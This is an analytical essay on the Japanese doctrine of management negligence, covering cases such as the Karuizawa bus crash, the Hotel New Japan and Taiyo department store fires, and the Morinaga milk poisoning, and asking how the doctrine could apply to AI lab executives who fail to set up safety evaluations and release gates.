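# Holding AI lab executives responsible for failing to build adequate safety systems

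## What management negligence is and what it asks about an executive

Management negligence (*kanri kashitsu*) is a doctrine of Japanese criminal law. It allows a court to convict an executive for deaths that happened because he or she never set up the staff, equipment, plans and rules that would have prevented them. Its best-known cases concern hotel fires, and courts have reasoned in a similar way about food poisoning and transport accidents. The doctrine is relevant to artificial intelligence because the heads of companies that build the most capable AI models make similar decisions about how many people work on safety, what tests a model has to pass, and who can stop a release.

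Such convictions can seem puzzling because the executive is almost never the immediate cause of the harm. Early on 15 January 2016, a coach taking a ski party from Tokyo to the mountains sped up on a downhill road near Karuizawa, missed a curve and fell down a cliff. The crash killed fifteen people, thirteen of them university students, and injured another 26, according to Jiji Press' *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa* (2026). The driver, who had made the mistake, was among the dead. Prosecutors charged the company's president and its operations manager, neither of whom had been on the bus. The Nagano District Court (2023) sentenced the president to three years in prison and the manager to four, and the Tokyo High Court (2026) dismissed both appeals.

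The trial court accepted that the driver's error was the direct cause of the crash, but found that his lack of skill could not have caused it on its own, because the crash began with the decision to have him drive that tour. The company had hired him seventeen days earlier, and the manager knew from the job interview that he had not driven a large bus in about five years at his previous firm. The president had no direct dealings with the driver. *輸送安全を担う企業トップの過失犯* (船山, 2024), a commentary on the judgment by the legal scholar Yasunori Funayama, explains that the president's fault lay in earlier events. In February 2015 government inspectors had told the president and the manager that the company's roll calls, driver instruction and aptitude tests broke the rules. The manager changed nothing, and the president let him carry on.

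An executive can be held responsible for a disaster set off by someone outside the company. At the Kawaji Prince Hotel, a construction worker carelessly started a fire with the flame of a cutting tool, and 45 people died. In 1990 the Supreme Court held the person with the highest authority over the hotel's management responsible, because a fire plan, evacuation drills and proper fire doors would have saved the victims. But courts do not always convict senior officials. In April 2005 a commuter train entered a tight curve at about 115 km/h and overturned, on a stretch of track without an automatic stop device. Funayama's *脱線転覆事故における安全対策責任者の過失* records that the Kobe District Court acquitted the railway official responsible for safety measures.

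### The offence

Prosecutors in these cases rely on Article 211 of Japan's Penal Code, titled "Causing Death or Injury due to Negligence in the Pursuit of Social Activities" on Japanese Law Translation, the government's database of translated statutes. The maximum penalty is five years in prison or a fine of 1,000,000 yen, and the same penalty applies to gross negligence. Ordinary negligence carries only a fine, of up to 500,000 yen for a death and 300,000 yen for an injury. The English text still distinguishes imprisonment with work from imprisonment without work, the sentence the two Karuizawa defendants received. In 2025, the Ministry of Justice's amending act, *刑法等の一部を改正する法律*, replaced both with a single kind of imprisonment.

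"Social activities" is an awkward translation of *gyōmu*, which ordinarily means one's work or occupation but which courts read broadly. Sato (佐藤), in *刑法二一一条一項における業務上過失及び重大な過失の概念*, gives the usual definition as an activity that a person carries on repeatedly by virtue of a position in social life, and that endangers life or limb. Hobbies count, and so does a first attempt if the person intends to repeat it. Sato suspects that courts adopted this broad reading because they needed the word to cover careless motorists, and doubts that it is fair to defendants. Running a hotel or a bus company easily fits the definition. Releasing a general-purpose AI model fits less obviously, since much would depend on what the particular model can do.

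One limit of Article 211 is that it applies to people and not to companies, so after a disaster the prosecutor can only charge individuals. The defence lawyer Yasukuni Yoneda argued in the 1970s that this is too demanding of the people at the top of a large firm, who cannot in practice check every detail, and that the legislature should make the firm itself punishable. Inoue (井上, 1981) disagreed in *監督者の刑事過失について（二）*. He wrote that it is easy to trace accidents to the way businesses work, but that doing so does not remove the negligence of particular managers.

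The other limit is that Article 211 applies only when someone is killed or injured. A guide from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare contrasts this with the Industrial Safety and Health Act, under which a business commits an offence merely by having staff use a press without a working safety device, or work two metres up with no protection against falls. Under Article 211, an executive who runs a dangerous operation for ten years without any safety organisation commits no crime if no one is killed or injured.

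### The parts of negligence

Criminal law ordinarily punishes intentional acts, and negligence is the exception. Yamaguchi (2009), in *The Fundamental Principles of Criminal Law with Particular Focus on Negligence*, warned anaesthetists that the offence naturally tends to expand because it requires no intent, so the main task is to set its limits. He described negligence as the breach of two duties, to foresee reasonably foreseeable harm and to avoid reasonably avoidable harm. For an executive, it helps to separate four elements.

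The first is a duty of care, which must fall on this particular defendant. Foreseeability is whether a person in the defendant's position could have expected this kind of harm, and in how much detail. Avoidability is whether the missing measure would have prevented it. Causation is whether the breach led to the deaths. In the Karuizawa case, the court reasoned that if the two men had tested the new driver, they would have found his skills inadequate and kept him off the tour until he had learned, and the crash would not have happened. Funayama shows how easily the link between the manager's carelessness and the deaths could have been in doubt, for example if the manager had told the veteran driver on board to take the mountain section and the new driver had insisted on driving anyway. The manager testified that he had meant to give such an instruction, but the court found that he never gave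 it.

Scholars disagree about what makes a negligent act wrong. *A Study of Co-principals of Negligence* (Lou, 2022) explains that, under the older theory, a negligent crime differs from an intentional one only in the offender's state of mind. Under the newer theory, which now prevails, the wrong is the conduct itself, the breach of a duty of care. The newer theory suits cases against executives well because it focuses on what the defendant should have arranged. Lou objects that it can widen liability too far, since a breach of duty is easy to find in hindsight and may have contributed little to the result.

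Several people can be negligent about the same death. In a Yokohama hospital case that Lou discusses, nurses, anaesthetists and surgeons all failed to check the identity of patients who went to the wrong operating rooms, and the Supreme Court found each practitioner guilty. Similarly, the president can also be to blame when the driver made a mistake. The court examines the president's own conduct and does not have to transfer the driver's guilt to the president.

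That conduct is usually an omission. Ikeda (池田, 2009), in *刑事過失責任が問われる根拠*, explains that the law can treat a failure to act as equivalent to an act when a person responsible for preventing a harm could have prevented it and did not. The Supreme Court of Japan found such a failure in a health ministry official's "unthinkingly leaving the sale and use of the products as they were" (*Details of 2005 (A) 947*, 2015, an English summary of the ruling). The official had not made or sold the products, but his job was to prevent harm from medicines, which included consulting other parts of the ministry and pressing the people concerned to act.

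### Management and supervisory negligence

Japanese lawyers distinguish two ways a superior can be at fault. Supervisory negligence (*kantoku kashitsu*) is a failure to direct or check a subordinate whose mistake then causes the harm. An example is a warehouse foreman who watches a new forklift driver race round blind corners all week and says nothing, until the driver kills a colleague. Management negligence is a failure to set up the organisation safely. An example would be a care home owner who installs no alarms, writes no evacuation plan and leaves one untrained person on duty at night. If a visitor drops a cigarette and residents die in the fire, the owner may be guilty even though no employee did anything wrong.

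The distinction matters for AI because the harm may well come from a user, a thief or the model's own behaviour, without any carelessness by an employee. If prosecutors had to prove a subordinate's mistake, many such cases would fail at the start.

Courts do not always distinguish management negligence from supervisory negligence. The Nagano court called the president's fault supervisory, and Inagaki (稲垣), in *未熟運転の避止としての監督義務*, likewise treats both defendants as the driver's supervisors. Funayama finds this strange. He argues that keeping an unready driver off the road was a supervisory task the president shared with the manager, but that the president also had to provide what only a president can: a safety organisation within the company, enough drivers to end a chronic shortage, a way of knowing whether they were healthy, and training on the bus's electronically controlled gears. He would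 therefore convict the president of management negligence, with the supervisory failure as one part of it, and give him a heavier sentence than the manager, since he had more authority and set the company's attitude to safety. The argument is persuasive on these facts, because stopping that one driver would not have fixed the company's other failings, and another crash would have remained likely.

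Inoue argued that supervisory negligence in the strict sense requires an existing rule that the subordinate should have followed but did not. If the boss gives a bad order and the subordinate carries it out, the subordinate has made no mistake that the boss failed to prevent, and the boss is directly at fault. An AI engineer who releases an untested model on the chief executive's orders would be in that subordinate's position.

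The doctrine developed over several decades. According to Lou, the courts accepted in the Methanol Case of 1953 that careless people could be joint offenders. Larger accidents then raised the question of how senior a person could be held guilty. In 1967 the Supreme Court held that the organisers of a crowded shrine festival should have posted enough guards and arranged a one-way flow of visitors. In 1973, after the Morinaga milk poisoning, a court convicted a production chief but acquitted the plant's manager. The conviction rested on what became known as the anxiety theory (roughly, that a reasonable fear of harm is enough to require precautions). An oil spill case also ended in an acquittal, which Kamiyama (1989) discussed at a symposium on petrochemical accidents, in *Administrative and Supervisory Negligent Liability in the Sanseki Heavy Oil Spill Case*. The doctrine was clearest in the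 cases that followed great building fires, including those at the Kawaji Prince Hotel and the Hotel New Japan in Tokyo, because only management could have supplied the missing plans, drills and equipment.

### Five questions about an executive

A charge of management negligence comes down to five questions:

1. Did this executive have the duty to provide for safety, and the power to do it?
2. What system did he or she owe, in staff, equipment, plans and rules?
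3. Could a person in that position have foreseen this kind of harm?
4. Would the system have prevented it?
5. Was the executive entitled to rely on someone else to do the job?

In the Karuizawa case, the court began with the president's duty under the transport statutes. These require a bus company to appoint a specialist operations manager and respect his advice, but also to keep supervising him, so the president could not delegate the whole duty by appointing one. To decide what the duty required, the court looked at the company's competitors, which gave new drivers practical tests and training before letting them carry passengers. It saw no reason why this president could not have done the same.

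An executive's best defence is that they relied on others to do their jobs properly. The law has good reason to allow this, because nobody could run a large organisation while checking everyone's work. This principle of reliance came from traffic law. In 1966 Japan's Supreme Court held that a motorist may normally trust other drivers to obey the rules, and need not prepare for one who deliberately breaks them. Ten years later the Sapporo High Court applied similar reasoning to a hospital case, in which an experienced nurse had connected the cables of an electric scalpel wrongly and the patient was injured. The court convicted the nurse and acquitted the surgeon who had trusted her.

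Yoneda approved of that result. Funayama thinks the principle should not apply in an operating theatre, where the patient can do nothing to protect himself and the surgeon is in charge. Inoue took the middle position that the surgeon had no duty to inspect the cables beforehand, but a scalpel that cut poorly or an abnormal heart trace could have alerted the doctors that something was wrong. Inoue's version seems the most useful for executives. Trust is reasonable until a sign appears that it is misplaced. The bus company's president had received such a sign from government inspectors eleven months before the crash.

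### How an AI lab is organised

An AI lab is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to the public, businesses or governments. The chief executive hires the senior staff and divides money, people and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. The board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, but it relies heavily on what the executives choose to report.

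The safety team's job is to find, measure and reduce the dangers of the lab's models. Much of its work is running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might check whether a model can break into a computer network, gives useful help to someone making a biological weapon, or deceives the people overseeing it. Evaluations require time, computing power and early access to the model, and the safety team normally gets all three from the executives who want to release the product.

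A release gate is a rule that nobody may use or release a model until it meets stated safety conditions and a named person or body approves. The Nagano court found that the bus company had failed to take a similar measure, which was to confirm that the driver could handle the bus before letting him carry passengers. An AI model may have to pass the gate before staff use it inside the company, because a capable model with access to internal systems can do damage there too.

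Labs set out much of this in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of danger to the safeguards the lab promises to have in place. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A typical provision requires the lab to have certain protections working before it releases a model that evaluations show could substantially help an attacker. The bus company's president had to meet standards that the state wrote and its inspectors enforced, whereas a lab writes its own safety framework and its leaders can revise it.

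## Deciding which executive owed a safety system, and whether it would have worked

### The Hotel New Japan fire

In February 1982, a guest started a fire that killed 32 people at the Hotel New Japan, a ten-storey hotel in Tokyo with about 420 rooms. In 1993, the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the conviction of the hotel company's president over what he had failed to do in the years before the fire.

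A 1974 amendment to the Fire Service Act also applied to existing buildings. It gave this hotel until 31 March 1979 to fit sprinklers almost throughout or divide its floors into fire compartments, which are blocks of rooms closed off by fire-resistant walls and doors. The president took charge two months after that deadline. The main guest floors, from the fourth to the tenth, had no sprinklers, and only the fourth and seventh had compartments. On the other floors, plywood and flammable cloth covered the walls and ceilings, most bedroom doors were wooden, and the walls had gaps where pipes ran through.

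The new president insisted on approving even small expenses and cut costs so hard that no specialist serviced the fire doors or the emergency loudspeakers. Many of the doors stopped closing automatically. He also dismissed or moved large numbers of staff, but nobody rewrote the fire plan or reorganised the staff fire brigade to match. The hotel held one drill in almost three years, a token exercise in October 1981 after repeated complaints from the fire authority.

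The fire authority inspected the building about every six months and each time gave a list of defects to the general manager. He was also the hotel's fire manager, whom the Act requires large buildings to appoint to run their fire precautions. From July 1979 officials pressed for the sprinkler or compartment work almost every month. The president received the inspection notices and the general manager's reports, and the courts found that he understood the defects and could have afforded to fix them. In *川治プリンスホテル火災事件控訴審判決とホテルニュージャパン火災事件第一審判決*, a commentary on the trial judgment, Matsumiya (松宮, 1988) adds that about five months before the fire the authority formally ordered the hotel to fit sprinklers within a year. Because the year had not run out, prosecutors could not use the Fire Service Act's own penalties for disobeying the order, but they could still charge the president under Article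 211.

Shortly after 3.15 a.m. on 8 February 1982, a guest's cigarette set fire to the bed in room 938. A night employee put out the surface flames with an extinguisher, but they returned about a minute later, and the room's door was open. Within ten minutes the room and the corridor outside had flashed over, meaning almost everything in them that could burn caught fire at once. The fire spread through corridors, ceiling spaces and pipe shafts across most of the ninth and tenth floors. The staff had found it early, but nobody thought to ring the alarm bell or close the fire doors, hardly anyone woke or guided the guests, and the call to the fire brigade came very late. The fire killed 32 people and injured 24, some of them as they jumped or fell from windows.

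The court held that the president owed a duty because he had real authority over the running of the hotel. Measures beyond the general manager's authority, such as fitting sprinklers or compartments on the ninth and tenth floors, were the president's own responsibility. For everything else, he had to direct and supervise the general manager so that the hotel had a plan its staff knew, proper drills and working equipment. The court found nothing that would have made these measures difficult for him.

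At trial he had blamed the previous management for the missing sprinklers and said that the company had no money. The Tokyo District Court examined the hotel's accounts and concluded that he could have had the work finished before the fire if he had decided on it and made the effort. It sentenced him to three years in prison, without suspension. The general manager received 18 months, suspended for five years. According to Matsumiya, before this case and the Kawaji Prince Hotel case, courts had sent managers to prison over only one fire that they had not started themselves.

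### A fire manager with no power

The president of the Taiyo department store in Kumamoto had similar control over his company, but he died before his trial could begin. On 29 November 1973, during opening hours, fire broke out on a staircase where the store had stacked cardboard boxes of bedding in an unbroken line. The fire killed 104 people and injured 67. The store had no fire plan and had never held a drill, although the city's fire bureau had complained many times. The emergency stairs on the north side had been removed during building work and not replaced.

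A managing director was also charged but died during the trial. None of the three remaining defendants ran the company. They were the director in charge of personnel, the manager of the third-floor sales area, and a maintenance worker whom the store had registered as its fire manager. The trial court acquitted all three, but the appeal court convicted them and imposed suspended sentences of between one and two years, according to its judgment on the Courts of Japan website. In 1991 the Supreme Court of Japan restored the acquittals, for reasons that show the limits of the duty.

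The appeal court had convicted the personnel director partly because he sat on the board, which it thought should have pushed for a fire plan. The Supreme Court disagreed. The duty to protect people in a building belongs to the business that uses it, and in a company the representative director, the officer with legal power to run its affairs, normally carries that duty. Other directors have to monitor him under company law. But once they have appointed someone and given him the power to manage fire safety, they are not criminally negligent for his failures unless there are special circumstances, for example if they could not expect him to do the job at all. The Taiyo president owned nearly all the shares, chose the directors and gave orders to everyone directly. The board had kept no decisions about fire safety for itself.

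This makes sense as a general rule, since a board of thirteen cannot run a store's fire precautions by committee, but applying it here seems generous to the other directors. The court said they could leave the matter to the president because he walked round the store almost every day picking up cigarette ends and planned proper fire equipment for the enlarged building. But he had also left the store without a fire plan or drills despite repeated official complaints, which suggests that the other directors had good reason to doubt him.

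The maintenance worker's acquittal is easier to accept. He had joined the store in 1970 and had no staff under him. The post of fire manager had been vacant for some time, and the fire authorities were asking the store to name someone. After a former senior fire official who worked for the store turned the job down, the president had the maintenance worker registered. Soon afterwards, the worker learned at a meeting that the rules would require a fire manager to have proper standing in the company. He told the personnel director that he did not have it, but nothing changed. He could make his own decisions only about inspecting and refilling fire extinguishers.

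The court interpreted the fire regulations as requiring a fire manager to hold a managerial or supervisory position with enough authority to do the work. A fire manager could still ask his superiors for instructions or other departments for help. But this man would have had to ask the president or the managing directors to use their powers for every important step, so the court refused to hold him responsible as fire manager. It added that he had no duty to demand more authority or suggest a replacement, because his superiors knew he was unsuitable when they chose him. By the same reasoning, a head of safety at an AI lab who could only ask others to delay a release would be a poor defendant, and appointing such a person would do little to protect the chief executive.

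The court treated the floor manager's job title in much the same way. He was responsible for preventing fires on his floor, but that meant controlling naked flames and checking extinguishers, and nobody had told him to train staff to fight a fire. He did have to act once he was faced with a fire, and the court's minute-by-minute examination of what he did is important for avoidability.

A court can also convict an executive by looking past titles. In the Kawaji Prince Hotel case, the Supreme Court of Japan held responsible a director who ran the hotel day to day, although her husband was its representative director.

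### Several people with different duties

A building may have several managers, each in charge of a different part. The Sennichi department store building in Osaka had seven floors above ground. Its owner ran a store on the lower six, mixing its own sales areas with those of tenants, and a subsidiary ran a cabaret on the seventh. The shops closed at 9 p.m. and the cabaret at 11 p.m. The leases did not allow tenants to keep their own night watch, and the owner's staff handled fire safety outside opening hours.

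At about 10.25 p.m. on 13 May 1972, a fire started on the third floor while contractors for a tenant were doing electrical work there. Smoke rose to the cabaret through a lift shaft, two staircases and a ventilation duct. The guards could warn the cabaret only by telephoning from the ground floor on an outside line, and they forgot in their hurry to escape. One staircase, behind the cloakroom, was safe, but nobody had ever practised using it. The cabaret's only escape chute was damaged, and the staff did not know how to open it. The fire killed 118 people and injured 42.

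In 1990 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the convictions of three men, each for a different failure:

- The section manager who was fire manager for the department store should have had the fire shutters on the third floor closed, apart from those the contractors needed open, and had someone watch the work.
- The cabaret's manager, who was its own fire manager, should have planned for a fire on a lower floor and practised the escape.
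- The president of the company that ran the cabaret should have checked that his manager was doing this. He knew that the drills were inadequate, partly because nobody had repaired or replaced the escape chute.

The section manager argued that no regulation required the store to close its shutters at night. The court held that the owner had to take every practicable measure to stop a fire spreading, even if no regulation required it. This makes the ruling useful beyond buildings, particularly for an industry with few written safety rules. The manager also argued that the tenant should have supervised its own contractors. The court rejected this because the owner had taken on the job of protecting the building at night.

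He was a middle manager, like the floor manager at Taiyo, and a registered fire manager, like the maintenance worker there. He differed from both because closing shutters and posting a guard were part of his section's ordinary work, and he could order them himself or ask his immediate superior. The maintenance worker also had superiors he could ask, so the difference is one of degree. An employee still holds the duty if he needs approval for one item, but not if he needs it for everything important.

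One person's failure did not excuse another's. The cabaret's manager was still liable even though the guards had forgotten to telephone him, and the president was still liable even though he had a manager to organise drills. Each had to prepare his own part of the building for other people's mistakes.

### Finding the person inside a large organisation

The responsible executive is easy to identify when a company's owner is also its president, but in a ministry or a large company, responsibility may pass through several offices, and a court has to decide who held it. Japan's Supreme Court decided such a question in 2014, in a case about an artificial beach in the city of Akashi. Rubber plates that held the sand in place behind a jetty had broken, and the sea had sucked sand out from under the beach. In December 2001 the surface gave way under a four-year-old child, who was buried and died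 about five months later.

The city looked after the beach day to day under a permit from the national government, but the courts convicted a section chief at a local office of the national land ministry and gave him a suspended sentence of one year. Nakano (中野, 2016), in *過失不作為犯の作為義務の発生根拠及び帰属主体の特定に関する、近時の最高裁判例の判断手法の分析*, explains how the Supreme Court reasoned from the state's responsibility to his.

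The court began with the state, which had basic responsibility for safety because it owned the beach and the jetty and had never handed them over to the prefecture. Within the state, the local works office looked after this stretch of coast, and one of its sections dealt with coastal works and management. The court found that the permit had not passed the whole job to the city, because the agreement with the city did not say who should deal with something as unusual as repeated sinkholes, and the works office had already begun to work on the problem with the city. In deciding what the section chief himself had to do, the court relied on his position and duties, his authority, and what he had actually been doing. He had attended a meeting in June 2001 at which the city asked the state for help, visited the beach in July, and later decided to have consultants investigate. The court held that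 from the date of the June meeting he should have had the area fenced off, either by his own section or by asking the city or another office to do it.

The last of these factors, the work a person has actually taken on, can produce an unfair result. Nakano notes the standard objection that someone who starts to deal with a danger may become liable, while a colleague who did nothing about it escapes liability. This gives officials a reason to avoid getting involved. The Taiyo case partly addresses the objection. The personnel director there had taken an interest in fire safety and given advice about it, but his department had no responsibility for it, and the Supreme Court held that advice alone did not create a duty. At Akashi, the section's formal responsibilities already included managing the coast. The two decisions suggest that a person's actual work counts for much more when it fits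 an official responsibility.

The two cases also differ on whether a person must ask others to act. The Taiyo director had no duty to press the president for a fire plan, but the Akashi section chief had a duty to ask the city for fences, even though he had no clear power to give it orders. Nakano warns that turning a voluntary request into a criminal duty could broaden the offence dangerously. He accepts the duty in Akashi because the state had granted the city's permit and could supervise the city, and because the court was satisfied that the city would have agreed.

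Nakano is less comfortable with the overall method, in which a court first establishes that an organisation was responsible and then looks for an individual to carry that responsibility. A court that works this way may come to feel that somebody must be guilty. He thinks it was natural for the section chief to trust the city to look after its beach, especially since the sinkholes had apparently never hurt anyone before. The objection is serious because Article 211 reaches only individuals, which puts courts under pressure to blame one official for the failings of a whole organisation. The best safeguard is for the court to require proof that this particular person could have arranged the missing measure, as it did at Taiyo.

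### When an executive may rely on someone else

An executive who has appointed a safety officer will likely say that safety was the officer's job. The law allows this defence within limits. *Reliance Principle in Japanese Medical Criminal Law* (Lou, 2020) lists three conditions for it that are widely accepted in Japan. The division of work must be clear, the people involved must be properly trained and experienced, and they must actually trust each other, usually because they have worked together. In the Yokohama case, the court did not let the staff rely on each other, partly because the hospital had not made clear who should check the patients' identity.

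Scholars disagree about whether someone with a duty to supervise can use this defence. Some think that a supervisor who has come to trust a subordinate through daily work can leave certain tasks to them. Lou disagrees, because the defence would let superiors pass the risk of an unqualified assistant on to patients. But Lou would narrow the duty to supervise. A surgeon who had to watch every nurse and anaesthetist could not concentrate on the operation, and the patient would be worse off.

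The Taiyo judgment fits the more permissive view better. Although company law required the directors to monitor the president, the Supreme Court let them leave fire safety to him unless there was a special reason for doubt. A supervisor can therefore still trust the person being supervised, but must have grounds for that trust and react when those grounds disappear.

The president of the Hotel New Japan told the trial court that he had trusted the general manager to take proper precautions and the fire authority to give adequate guidance. The court replied that he had neglected to supervise the general manager and had even used his control of staff and money to obstruct him. The fire authority's guidance hardly helped his case either, since officials had spent more than two years telling him what was wrong. In any case, the president could not have delegated the duty to install sprinklers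 to the general manager, who had no power to order them.

The president of the Karuizawa bus company had a better argument. His company had begun as a security firm and entered the bus business only in 2014. He appointed an operations manager who had been in the industry since 1989. According to the Tokyo High Court, the manager had been president of another bus company, where he road-tested new drivers in an empty bus and made sure someone was always present to see drivers off. A newcomer could reasonably have assumed that the manager would do the same again.

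The government inspection in February 2015 removed the basis for that assumption. The manager hardly ever held the roll calls at which he was supposed to check that drivers were fit to leave, and he stamped the record sheets in advance to make it look as if he had. After the inspection the company bought alcohol testers and some software but changed little else. The reply the manager prepared for the regulator was full of false statements, and the president put his seal on it. In December the company moved the roll calls to a hut at the garage, and they then stopped completely. On 13 January 2016, the day before the coach left Tokyo, the regulator took one of the company's buses off the road for 20 days as a penalty.

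The president had made some effort. He took a training course for operations managers in July 2015 but failed the examination. He suggested keeping a qualified person at the hut to conduct roll calls. The manager said they could not spare anyone, and the president did not pursue it. In early January he heard that the new driver had little experience of large buses. He felt slightly uneasy but decided it would probably be all right. On the evening of the trip he went to the garage to see the driver, but the coach had already gone.

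The judges used these efforts mainly as evidence of what the president knew, though they could have treated them as signs of a conscientious man with a bad subordinate. The Nagano District Court gave him a shorter sentence than the manager but regarded his contribution to the crash as large. According to Funayama, the court reasoned that only he was responsible for correcting the manager's careless work. On appeal, both men argued that they could not have foreseen the crash, that they had broken no duty, and that any breach had not caused it, but the High Court rejected these arguments. The prosecution's task was easier because the company was small, with 18 drivers, and because the president had driven the same kind of ski tour the winter before and knew how hard the mountain roads were.

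None of the presidents convicted in these cases avoided liability by pointing to a safety officer. Appointing one can reduce what an executive has to do personally, but only if the officer has enough authority and staff, and the executive deals with whatever the officer cannot order and acts on signs that the arrangement is failing. An executive who passes a warning about someone to that same person, without checking what happens next, has very little defence.

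### Whether the missing system would have saved anyone

To judge avoidability, a court has to compare what happened with something that did not happen.

In the Hotel New Japan case, the courts worked through this comparison in stages, starting with the equipment. Sprinklers would have come on when flames began to spread along the ceiling of room 938 and, unless something unusual went wrong, would have kept the fire in that room. With compartments, which could each cover no more than 100 square metres, room 938 would have been grouped with its two neighbours, 940 and 942, and shut off from the corridor by self-closing steel doors. The fire might eventually have reached the neighbouring rooms, but it would have stayed inside the compartment. There would have been no series of flashovers, no spread through the pipe shafts, and no smoke in the corridor thick enough to make escape almost impossible.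 Flames could still have climbed from the windows to the tenth floor, but that would have taken some time, and the tenth floor would have had its own compartments.

The courts also found that with working equipment, a plan and proper drills, the staff would have found it easier to fight the fire early, warn the guests and lead them out. They concluded that all of this together made it highly probable that the guests would have avoided death and injury, and the Supreme Court found nothing unreasonable in that reasoning.

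The president's lawyers had argued that the staff's incompetence on the night was the real cause of the deaths and broke the causal link to the missing sprinklers. The trial court answered that the fire authority had repeatedly complained about the lack of drills, so the president should have expected the staff to do badly in a fire, and that preventing this was part of his duty. This reasoning makes it hard for an executive to blame staff for lacking training that he was supposed to give them.

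At Taiyo the same kind of comparison helped a defendant, the floor manager. He reached the staircase, saw what looked like one burning box and sent for an extinguisher. He moved other boxes out of the way and then shouted for someone to lower the fire shutter. An employee pressed the button, but the fire melted a fuse and the shutter stopped halfway. The flames reached the sales floor about one minute after he first saw them. The Supreme Court accepted that he could have kept the fire out if he had stepped onto the landing, seen how bad it was and closed the shutter at once. But he had done what he could in the time, and employees who got there before him had reacted in the same way. The court also doubted that earlier drills would have ensured that someone closed the shutter within that minute.

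Even the appeal court had convicted him only in relation to people on the third to fifth floors, because it could not be sure that prompt action by him would have saved those on the sixth floor and above.

Matsumiya criticizes how the Hotel New Japan trial judgment treated the general manager, who had no power to install sprinklers or fire compartments and whom the president prevented from taking many of the other precautions. Matsumiya argues that, in principle, the manager should answer only for the deaths he could have prevented by doing what was realistically open to him. The trial court instead held him and the president responsible for the same victims. Matsumiya admits that he cannot tell from the judgment whether assessing the two men separately would have changed the result.

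Critics can go further and call the whole exercise guesswork, because nobody can observe how trained staff would have behaved on that night. Judges also know how the disaster unfolded, so they can easily think of a measure that would have stopped it. Nakano raises a related worry about the Akashi case. When the missing measure is as simple as a fence, hardly anyone can say that it was too difficult, so the verdict depends almost entirely on whether the defendant could have foreseen the accident.

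The broadest version of this criticism would prevent courts from ever convicting a person for doing nothing, because any case about a failure to act requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The comparison also rests on evidence, since engineers know when sprinklers come on and how long a fire door holds. Courts sometimes decide that a measure would have made no difference. In the Kawaji case, Matsumiya records, the trial judges dropped the allegation about the outside emergency stairs because better stairs would not have changed who died.

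This reply is much stronger for equipment than for drills. A sprinkler works automatically, but an evacuation depends on several people each doing the right thing in turn. Suppose, for illustration, that trained staff had a 90% chance of doing each of three things: raising the alarm in time, closing the fire doors, and getting the guests to the right stairs. If these chances are independent, all three succeed only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That would be a very good reason to hold drills, but weak support for the claim that a particular guest would have lived.

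This objection doesn't undermine the conviction of the hotel's president, because sprinklers alone would probably have kept the fire in one room. The general manager's conviction is harder to defend, because his part of the duty consisted mostly of plans, drills and maintenance, and in the Taiyo case the Supreme Court was unwilling to assume that drills would have worked. The circumstances were different, since the hotel's night staff had several minutes and the floor manager at Taiyo had one. Still, the courts accepted a high probability in the hotel case and looked for something closer to certainty in the Taiyo case, and they have not explained the difference well.

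Whether a missing safety measure would have worked can be less uncertain when the measure would have stopped the dangerous activity altogether. In the Karuizawa case, proper checks would have kept the driver off the tour, so the court did not have to imagine how a better-trained driver would have handled the bends. Inagaki similarly describes the duty as one of preventing unskilled driving.

There was strong evidence that checks would have revealed the problem. In December 2015 the driver scored in the bottom 3% on an aptitude test, and the results included a warning that he tended to react wrongly to sudden events. The company had not arranged that test. An earlier test at his previous firm had shown that he tended to hurry and paid too little attention to the road, but the company never obtained the results. The manager also did not ask how a trip the driver shared with a colleague a few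 days before the crash had gone. The colleague testified that the driver ran a wheel off the road once and missed two gear changes, after which the colleague took over the driving.

A rule that holds something back until it passes a test is therefore easier to defend in court than a plan for responding to failures, provided the test would have found the fault. This applies to release gates at AI labs. If a lab released a model without running an evaluation that would have exposed the danger, a court could reason much as it did about the bus driver. But if the best evaluations available at the time would have missed the danger, the model would have passed the gate anyway, and the lack of a gate would not have caused the harm.

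## Deciding whether the executive could have foreseen the harm

To convict an executive, prosecutors must prove both that the missing measure would have saved lives and that the executive could have foreseen the harm. Most contested cases depend on how specific that foresight has to be. Railway presidents, for example, all know that trains sometimes derail, but hardly any could predict at which curve the next derailment will happen.

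### How much detail the courts require

Japanese courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the basic course of events that led to the harm, not its details. The usual wording goes back to the Sapporo High Court's 1976 ruling on a nurse who wrongly connected an electric scalpel. The court held that she had to be able to foresee only that her mistake might disturb the current and injure the patient, not exactly how it would burn him. It also warned that negligence would have no limits if a vague unease were enough.

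A later case concerned a fire in the Ikoma railway tunnel, between Osaka and Nara. A contractor joining power cables left out one of two copper plates meant to carry stray current into the ground. The current passed through the body of the connector instead, burned a carbon path into it over a long period, and started a fire. As Funayama records, passengers on a passing train inhaled poisonous gas, which killed one person and injured 43. The Supreme Court of Japan held in December 2000 that the contractor could have foreseen a fire, even if he could not have foreseen the carbon path.

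In May 2026 the Tokyo High Court took the same approach to the Karuizawa bus crash. The defence argued that the president and the manager would have had to foresee something as bizarre as an experienced professional driver failing to brake on a steep descent. The court disagreed, approving the trial judges' view that a general anxiety is not enough but that nobody has to foresee each mistake a driver will make. The president already knew enough about the road, the driver and the manager that he could have foreseen a serious crash.

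Lawyers can still dispute the result of the test, because they can describe the same accident in more or less detail. Anyone could have foreseen a fire at the Hotel New Japan, but not that a guest would set fire to the bed in room 938. Since the 1970s, courts and scholars have disagreed about how general the description may be.

### The Morinaga milk poisoning and the anxiety theory

In the summer of 1955, babies across western Japan fell ill after drinking powdered milk from the Morinaga company's factory in Tokushima. More than 100 of them died, and over 12,000 were poisoned. The factory added a little disodium phosphate to keep the milk stable. It had bought the chemical from the same dealer before without trouble, but this time the dealer supplied an industrial by-product that contained arsenic. The factory had not ordered a grade fit for food or medicine, and it did not test the delivery.

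A trial court at first acquitted both the production chief and the plant's manager. Higher courts ordered a new trial, and in 1973 the Tokushima District Court convicted the production chief. The court reasoned that he did not need to have thought of arsenic, because anyone who puts a chemical that was not made for food into babies' milk ought to feel some unease about what might be in it. It said this unease obliged him to order a guaranteed grade or test what arrived.

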